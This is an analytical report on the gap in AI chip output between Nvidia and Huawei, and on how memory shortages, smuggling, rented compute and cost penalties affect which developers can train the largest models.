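Epoch AI estimates each company's output by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their speed relative to an H100. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is nearly seven times as fast, equivalent to 3.9 H100s compared with 0.59 for Huawei's. Nvidia therefore produces about 26 times as much computing capacity, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, Huawei produces only 6% as much as Nvidia.

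The speed gap per chip will probably widen. In 8-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950, and its Rubin chip, which is only starting to ship in volume, is 17.5 times as fast.

Neither company is its country's only supplier. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip output at about 80%, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. On the American side, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone.

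### Memory is the bottleneck

Huawei's output depends mainly on how much memory it can get. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by their speed relative to an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
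| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM. The stockpile of imported HBM dates from late 2024, when the United States announced export controls on HBM a month before enforcing them. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China during that month, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

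China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT will process 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches each level only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. The estimate would be much too low if CXMT expanded early in the year.

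If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing capacity as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. By 2028, its memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte rises to 9 times. The weaker performance of Huawei's chips then matters almost as much as the shortage of memory.

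The next table shows why. The memory sizes and Huawei's speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, except for the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which Epoch AI reports.

| Chip | Year | Memory (GB) | 8-bit petaFLOPS | PetaFLOPS per 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2023 | 141 | 2.0 | 14 |
| B300 | 2025 | 279 | 4.5 | 16 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 17.5 | 61 |
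| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 2026 | 96 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 2026 | 144 | 1.0 | 7 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2027 | 288 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 288 | 3.6 | 13 |

The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but also has twice as much memory. With a fixed supply of memory, Huawei could make only half as many 960DTs, so total computing capacity would stay the same. Huawei could put less memory on each chip, but then it would need more computing dies, and SMIC's output might become the limit.

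More smuggling wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia either. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with Chinese HBM capacity 18 times that of late 2026, Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents, less than Nvidia makes in 2026.

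### How much of the shortfall comes from the process node

The older process accounts for a fairly small part of the 25-fold gap. SMIC makes the computing dies, while the HBM shortage comes from China's young memory industry and export controls on memory. The fourfold gap in the number of chips would therefore remain in 2026 even if SMIC had TSMC's best process.

The node contributes to the gap in performance per chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC's N+3 process is about as dense as TSMC's N6, a refinement of its 7nm process. That puts N+3 about one full node behind the process Nvidia uses for Blackwell, and moving to the Blackwell process would make a die 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. If Huawei could use that process for the same number of chips, with the same memory, its output would rise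 from 880,000 to 1.2–1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 5–7% of Nvidia's. The 3nm process used for Rubin would instead multiply Huawei's output by 2.6, to about 10% of Nvidia's.

Slower chips also use more of the scarce parts for the same computing power. Matching one B300 in 8-bit arithmetic takes 4.5 Ascend 950DTs, which use 4.5 times as many packages and at least 430 GB of HBM, compared with 279 GB for the B300. Advanced packaging is also in short supply in China, according to TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry*. Part of the extra demand comes from Huawei's smaller dies and weaker design, so a better manufacturing process would remove only some of it.

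Low yields matter less while memory is scarce. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, that SMIC's yield at 7nm is only 26%. At that yield, a wafer with room for 140 of the Ascend 950's dies gives Huawei enough for 18 chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 4,900 wafers a month, before any losses in packaging. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month, so Huawei would need about 8% of it, or about 4% if the yield were 50%.

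The node would matter much more if Huawei could get all the memory it wanted, because better yields or a denser process would then raise its output directly. A wafer of B300s provides about 81 petaFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic at a 60% yield, while a wafer of Ascend 950s provides 35 at a 50% yield and 18 at 26%. If SMIC devoted all 60,000 wafers a month to Ascend 950s, it could produce roughly 7 to 13 million H100-equivalents a year, or 30–55% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

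### Why the forecasts differ

The most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts assume different limits on production. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With only Chinese HBM, they expected 250,000 to 300,000. The higher estimate reflects how many processor dies SMIC can make, while the lower one is limited by how much HBM CXMT can make.

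Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million falls between the two because Huawei found other memory. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks enough was left for several hundred thousand more chips. Huawei also used slower memory in the 950PR, which accounts for half of its expected production. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale.

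In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, of the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed two levels of output for Huawei and calculated the consequences of each. In the middle case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. In the high case, it makes twice as many. McGuire also assumed that Nvidia's output would grow by 50% a year, to about 10 million chips in 2027, and that the company would keep moving to faster chips.

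| Source | Huawei's chips in 2026 | Share of output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | – |
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | about 2% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | under 4% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | over 5 million | – |
| IFP | – | 1–2% of US output (all Chinese chips) |

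The assumptions about Huawei differ by a factor of two or more, but all the estimated shares are below 5%. Nvidia's growth explains much of why the shares are so low. In McGuire's high case, Huawei doubles its production in 2027 and its share still falls to 2%.

Analysts also disagree about SMIC. McGuire suggested that nearly all of Huawei's earlier Ascend chips might have used TSMC dies that Huawei obtained illegally, with few or no dies coming from SMIC. In March 2026, the chip analysis firm TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 would not be viable for AI chips because their large dies would have low yields. Two months later, its *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) described a way around the problem, using smaller dies, advanced packaging and perhaps a doubling of SMIC's capacity. Huawei had already chosen smaller dies for the 950.

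SMIC's present capacity is also uncertain. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, SMIC aims to increase capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from about 20,000. That is less than half the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues gave for the end of 2025. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* describes a possible second source of 7nm chips, Hua Hong. None of this changes the 2026 estimate much, because even 20,000 wafers a month would be several times the number needed to match Huawei's memory supply. New capacity is also slow to yield finished chips. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of wafer processing to final packaging, while TSMC needs about three months for similar nodes.

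### Imports, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese developers have more computing capacity than Chinese-made chips provide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total. The smuggled amount equals three-quarters of what Huawei will produce in 2026.

The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because Epoch AI had to estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. It used two methods. The first, based on supply, added up the chips that indictments and journalists reported missing or diverted, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the total. The second multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

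Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing capacity in the reported cases. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, so the supply-side estimate depends heavily on how those two cases turn out. Trade records provide some separate support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

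Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but they may still be cheaper. At $80,000, twice its usual price, a B300 would cost about $18,000 per petaFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic, compared with about $37,000 for the Ascend 950DT at its September price. However, a buyer of smuggled chips goes without normal support and risks losing the shipment.

Legal imports could add far more. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell H200s to China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Exporters must show that the sales do not hurt American buyers, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. But as of May, no H200s had shipped, according to the article on SoylentNews. US rules required buyers to use the chips only inside China, but the Chinese government's restrictions on Nvidia hardware ruled that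 out. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing capacity in one year than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029.

Renting chips abroad avoids both the customs problem and the shortage of Chinese chips. According to ServerNews, IFP estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them in foreign clouds. IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. It expects American-designed chips to make up about 65% of that total.

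IFP's total for 2026 looks plausible. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the smuggled chips, Huawei's 2026 output and the rented capacity gives 3.7 million. Other Chinese chipmakers and further smuggling could supply much of the remaining gap.

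### What Horinger shows about supply

Even Huawei, which doesn't have to compete with other buyers for its own chips, has installed computing capacity at Horinger equal to only about 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity by measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images, working out how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the chips could use, and then inferring the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

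Horinger is growing quickly from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. It expects 104,000 by the end of 2026 but only 141,000 by early 2028. About 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied, which suggests that developers there have space and power for more chips than they have installed.

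Other Chinese sites are larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes one, possibly used by ByteDance, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks the site also uses Ascend 910Cs and projects that it will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, which is still only about a third of Colossus 2's current capacity.

### American buyers also compete for memory

Nvidia's customers get far more chips, but they can't buy as many as they want either. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027, as other chip designers take a larger share. According to early reports, Nvidia's next flagship, Rubin Ultra, would have 1,000 GB of memory, but the company is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB.

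The shortage also limits how many older chips Nvidia can make. IFP points out that the Hopper and Blackwell generations compete for much of the same memory, packaging and TSMC capacity. Three million H200s contain about as much memory as 1.5 million B300s, and the same number of computing dies. Making those H200s would therefore mean giving up the 1.5 million B300s, which have slightly more total 8-bit performance than the H200s.

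Memory is scarce, and Rubin provides about four times as much 8-bit arithmetic per gigabyte as the B300 or the H200. Rubin needs a newer type of HBM, so Nvidia can't use memory made for the older chips in it. But memory makers can shift production to the newer type over time, and Nvidia can earn more from each gigabyte by putting it in a faster chip. So a developer that hopes to save money by buying newly made chips of an older design may find few available.

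## Budget arithmetic: does a modest penalty change who trains the largest models?

A developer that pays 1.5 times as much for the same computing as an equally funded rival reaches a given training run size about three to five months later. The delay is short because the largest runs grow several-fold every year. Budgets usually differ by more than the penalty. Alphabet's capital spending in 2026, for example, is about six times Alibaba's. A modest penalty can therefore change the ranking of developers with similar budgets, but it rarely keeps one out of the leading group.

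This answer assumes the developer can buy all the chips it can afford, which many Chinese developers can't do. It also assumes that higher costs now don't reduce the developer's later income, and analysts disagree about that.

### From cost penalty to delay

Suppose the largest training run grows by a factor g every year, from C₀ today to C₀ × gᵗ after t years. A developer with the same budget and a cost penalty k can only train a model with 1/k as much compute. It reaches C₀ when

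C₀ × gᵗ / k = C₀, so t = ln k / ln g

| Penalty k | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 | g = 4.5 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 14 months | 11 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 25 | 3.5 years | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |

Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while training compute grew four- to fivefold (midpoint 4.5). The other two rates come from Epoch AI's 2026 data. The 25 in the bottom row is the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, not a cost penalty. That row gives the delay for a developer that can get only 1/25 as much computing as its rival, whatever it offers to pay.

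A 1.5-fold penalty equals about a year of progress in chip performance per dollar, but only a few months of growth in training compute, because spending grows too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual growth in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

The formula also assumes a constant penalty, which holds only if the developer keeps upgrading its chips, always one generation late. If it had to keep buying the same chips while its rivals upgraded, its runs would grow only 3.5-fold a year. Its lag would increase from four months for the leader's current run to 11 months for the leader's run two years from now.

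### Growth rates in 2026

The fivefold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The estimate is less certain for the past year because leading companies disclose little about their recent models. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still that of Grok 4 in 2025, which used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The largest data centre is easier for outsiders to track. Epoch AI finds that the record size has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. When it varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. But a data centre's size only loosely limits a training run, because a developer can use part of a site or connect several.

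The compute used in training runs has grown faster than the computing power of the machines, partly because the runs have become longer. Their length has increased about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. A 1.5-fold penalty would then delay a developer by nearly four months instead of three.

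Growth could slow even more later in the decade. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total, which roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that the top labs can't keep increasing their share of that total for long. Once their share stops rising, continued fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. If the largest runs only doubled each year, a 1.5-fold penalty would delay a developer by seven months.

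The record also rises in jumps. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A developer with a 1.5-fold penalty could catch up during such a pause if its own clusters kept growing.

### How the penalty compares with differences in budget

The table shows capital spending by the largest American and Chinese technology companies. The American figures are plans for 2026 from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They total $740 billion, which is close to the figure of nearly $700 billion in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The Chinese figures are less precise and use an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

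| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | plan |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | plan |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | plan |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | plan |
| Tencent | about $49 billion | third quarter × 4 |
| Alibaba | about $35 billion | second and third quarters × 2 |
| ByteDance | $23–70 billion | conflicting reports |

Tencent's annual rate is probably too high. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reported that the company spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reported that Alibaba spent 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter and 50.5 billion in the third. *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (Malik, 2025) cited a ByteDance plan to spend $23 billion. Aesop Academy (2026), an obscure website, later gave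 a figure of $70 billion, which the company had not confirmed.

Amazon plans to spend about 1.5 times as much as Meta, so a 1.5-fold penalty is as large as the whole range among the four American companies. It is small compared with the gap between Alphabet and Alibaba. At fivefold annual growth, a sixfold difference in budget equals about 13 months of growth, and the penalty would add three more months.

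Capital spending is a poor measure of what companies spend on training. Some of it pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance, as Axios notes, and much of the computing it buys serves other purposes. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so they appear in these figures mainly through their suppliers. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. Only a small part of such budgets pays for a model's final training run. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research computing went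 to experiments.

The largest companies can therefore afford a single run even with a penalty. In the opening example, $1 billion of chips performed 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. At that rate, a 100-day run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, five times the size of Grok 4's, would need $7.4 billion of chips, or $11 billion with a 1.5-fold penalty.

Alibaba's capital spending could cover either amount. The smaller Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax could afford neither, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The penalty would exclude only a developer that could raise $7.4 billion but not $11 billion.

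### Five hypothetical developers

Suppose five developers have annual computing budgets of $60 billion, $50 billion, $36 billion, $18 billion and $4 billion. The table shows how much compute each would get if it alone paid a penalty, followed by its new rank. Compute is measured in billions of dollars' worth at the price the other four pay.

| Developer | No penalty | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 25 |
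|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (1st) | 40 (2nd) | 20 (3rd) | 2.4 (5th) |
| B | 50 (2nd) | 33 (3rd) | 17 (4th) | 2.0 (5th) |
| C | 36 (3rd) | 24 (3rd) | 12 (4th) | 1.4 (5th) |
| D | 18 (4th) | 12 (4th) | 6 (4th) | 0.7 (5th) |
| E | 4 (5th) | 2.7 (5th) | 1.3 (5th) | 0.2 (5th) |

With a 1.5-fold penalty, A loses its lead and B drops behind C. Whether the penalty excludes anyone from the leading group depends on how one defines that group. Suppose it includes every developer with at least a quarter of the largest developer's compute, which at fivefold growth means no more than ten months behind. Without penalties, A to D all belong. A 1.5-fold penalty would exclude only D, which was already near the cutoff. A threefold penalty would also exclude C, and a 25-fold shortage would exclude any of them.

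Under this definition, a 1.5-fold penalty excludes only developers whose budgets are between 25% and 37.5% of the leader's. If several developers face the same penalty, as Chinese companies that buy the same domestic chips might, their ranking relative to one another does not change.

Epoch AI's estimates for the real leaders show a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the renamed xAI, 0.6 million. A 1.5-fold penalty on OpenAI alone would have moved it from first to third, just behind Anthropic. The same penalty on SpaceXAI alone would have left it fifth, with just under a quarter of OpenAI's capacity. The estimates are too uncertain to establish the true order, since the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

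SpaceXAI also shows that total computing capacity does not determine who trains the largest model. It had the least capacity of the five, yet it trained Grok 4. The share of its computing that a company puts into a single run can matter more than a 50% difference in cost.

### What less compute does to a model

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's prediction error to the compute used to train it. In the common form, part of the error is unavoidable and the rest shrinks as a power of compute:

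error = unavoidable error + a × C^(−α)

Here a is a constant and α sets how quickly the error falls. The best-known fit, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), implies an α of about 0.15. A developer with 1.5 times less compute would have about 6% more avoidable error (1.5^0.15 ≈ 1.06).

Better algorithms can make up for this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites evidence that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, about a 2.5-fold improvement each year. If language models now improve at a similar rate and training compute grows fivefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year. The capability delay is then ln k / ln 12.5 years, if all developers have the same algorithms.

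The last column of the next table converts that delay into points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in 2024.

| Penalty | Extra avoidable error | Capability delay | Points on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6% | 2 months | 2 |
| 3 | 18% | 5 months | 6 |
| 25 | 62% | 15 months | 18 |

Two points separated Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-5.2, which were about level. Even if training compute, and not algorithms, had driven the index entirely, a 1.5-fold penalty would change it by only 3.5 points.

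These figures may well overstate the effect of compute. By the same method, Kimi K2 Thinking, with an estimated 1/120 of Grok 4's compute, should have scored more than 20 points lower than Grok 4. It scored only two points lower, though distillation may partly explain why the gap was smaller than predicted. The best Chinese models lag by a measured six or seven months, which is longer than a 1.5-fold penalty would explain but much shorter than a 25-fold shortage would suggest.

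### Can money and software make up for older chips?

Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argued in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) that advanced chips simply reduce the cost of AI, and that a country can reduce that cost in other ways. It can write more efficient software, connect more chips, or save on engineering, data and energy. He also expected the Chinese government and companies to accept higher costs for technology they considered strategic.

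The arithmetic supports much of this for a modest penalty. Chips are only part of a developer's expenses, so total costs rise by a smaller percentage than the price of computing. Anthropic's 2025 projections, as summarised by Epoch AI, put total costs at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for computing to serve users. If all that computing had cost 1.5 times as much, total costs would have risen by $3.4 billion, or 35%.

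The argument that better software can make up for older chips is weaker, because rivals on newer chips can use the same improvements. At the rate Pilz and colleagues cite, five months of algorithmic progress would offset a 1.5-fold penalty, but the gap with rivals closes only if the developer with older chips improves its software faster or keeps its methods secret. Kumar counts China's openly published models as an advantage, but publishing them also helps American competitors, who publish much less of their own work.

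Kumar also saw signs that the benefits of the best models were levelling off. Epoch AI's index has not levelled off since, so developers can't assume the leaders will stop improving.

The biggest problem is supply. Alibaba, which has plenty of money for an AI developer, planned in September 2026 to expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Two months later its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might lower its long-term computing targets and investment plans because rules on computing were changing around the world. Alibaba also blamed part of its higher spending on rising component prices, so some of the extra money bought no extra computing.

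### Does the penalty compound?

The opposing view is that a developer faces the penalty repeatedly, because it needs compute for experiments, final training runs and serving customers, whose payments fund the next model. IFP makes a similar argument about countries, saying that more compute lets a country try more training methods, support more AI companies and give each user's query more processing. Blablová and Rahman accept that Chinese developers can train frontier models on chips a generation behind, but think the extra cost will put them at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

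*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes the feedback loop behind this concern. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI.

Anthropic's 2025 figures show how strong the effect could be within a single year. Revenue was $4.5 billion and serving users cost $2.7 billion, which left $1.8 billion. Investors had to supply the other $2.3 billion of the $4.1 billion research computing budget. With a 1.5-fold penalty, serving the same users would have cost $4.05 billion and left only $0.45 billion. The same money from investors would have brought the research computing budget to $2.75 billion, which, at 1.5 times the price, would have bought 2.2 times less compute.

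That example assumes that the penalty is as large for serving users as for training, which is often false for the H200. IFP estimates that the H200 costs about the same as Blackwell for many serving workloads, though up to five times as much for those that suit Blackwell best.

A simple model shows what happens over several years. Two developers start with equal budgets, but one pays a penalty k. Let x be its compute as a fraction of its rival's, so x starts at 1/k. Suppose that relative revenue is x^ε, where ε measures how strongly revenue depends on compute. If ε is 0, a developer with half the compute earns as much as its rival, and if ε is 1, it earns half as much. Both developers spend the same share of this year's revenue on next year's compute, so

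next year's x = x^ε / k

If ε is below 1, the gap in compute eventually settles at k^(1/(1−ε)). The table shows the gap for a penalty of 1.5. In the last row, half of the developer's budget comes from investors or a parent company and doesn't depend on how much the developer earns.

| How revenue depends on compute | At first | After 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ε = 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
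| Moderately (ε = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| Strongly (ε = 0.8) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| In proportion (ε = 1) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.1 | no limit |
| In proportion, half the budget from outside | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The penalty compounds without limit only if revenue is proportional to compute and the developer has no outside funding. In that case, if a rival's compute grew fourfold a year, the penalised developer's would grow only 2.7-fold. If revenue depends only moderately on compute, the rival's compute settles at 2.25 times the penalised developer's, which doubles the delay to about 6–11 months.

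Anthropic's rise suggests that ε is well below 1 among the leading companies. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. Yet its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. Anthropic counts sales through cloud platforms more generously, which exaggerates its lead. Even so, a better product evidently more than made up for having much less compute, though one pair of companies can't establish a general rule.

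The other half of the loop, from revenue to compute, looks stronger. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is now growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But investors can also fund compute before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google agreed to cover some of the possible losses on most of that debt, so a developer without such backers might have borrowed much less.

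Compounding is therefore a bigger risk for small independent developers than for large companies with other businesses. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax have fallen to about a tenth of their earlier highs, which makes it harder for them to raise money. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for chips with money from their shopping and games businesses, but that money is limited. In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan and Tencent's was negative 69 billion yuan.

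Alibaba also provides some direct evidence that limited access to chips reduces revenue. Its cloud revenue grew by 53% in the third quarter, but Wu expects growth of only 30–45% next year, partly because of new export controls and uncertain supplies. However, that forecast reflects a shortage, whereas a developer that could buy enough chips at 1.5 times the price would not have to turn customers away.

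### Wider access and the lead of the largest spenders

Whether a delay of a few months matters depends on whether a developer wants to reach a certain capability or to be first. Pilz and colleagues distinguish these goals by describing two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms.

The **access effect** is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. For example, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. The **performance effect** is that the same budget buys a better model each year. Large spenders benefit too, so they can stay ahead while everyone else gains access to the performance large spenders had before.

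Because of the access effect, a modest penalty has almost no bearing on whether a developer eventually reaches a fixed capability. Chips improve 1.49-fold and algorithms 2.5-fold a year, so the cost of that capability falls by a factor of about 3.7 each year. A 1.5-fold penalty would delay even a developer whose budget never grew by only four months.

The same developer would fall further behind the leader every year, with or without the penalty. The leader's spending on training grows about 3.5-fold annually, so the gap in compute grows by that factor too. A 1.5-fold penalty widens the gap as much as four months of the leader's budget growth. Large spenders may also have cheaper in-house chips and better proprietary algorithms.

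Pilz and colleagues identify conditions that change how much the lead is worth. If a task has a performance ceiling, smaller developers catch up once the leaders reach it. For example, a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a better model. In financial trading, a slightly better model can win most of the profit, so even a two-month delay could be expensive. A company that arrives first may also keep its customers after rivals have matched its model, because those customers already use products built on it.
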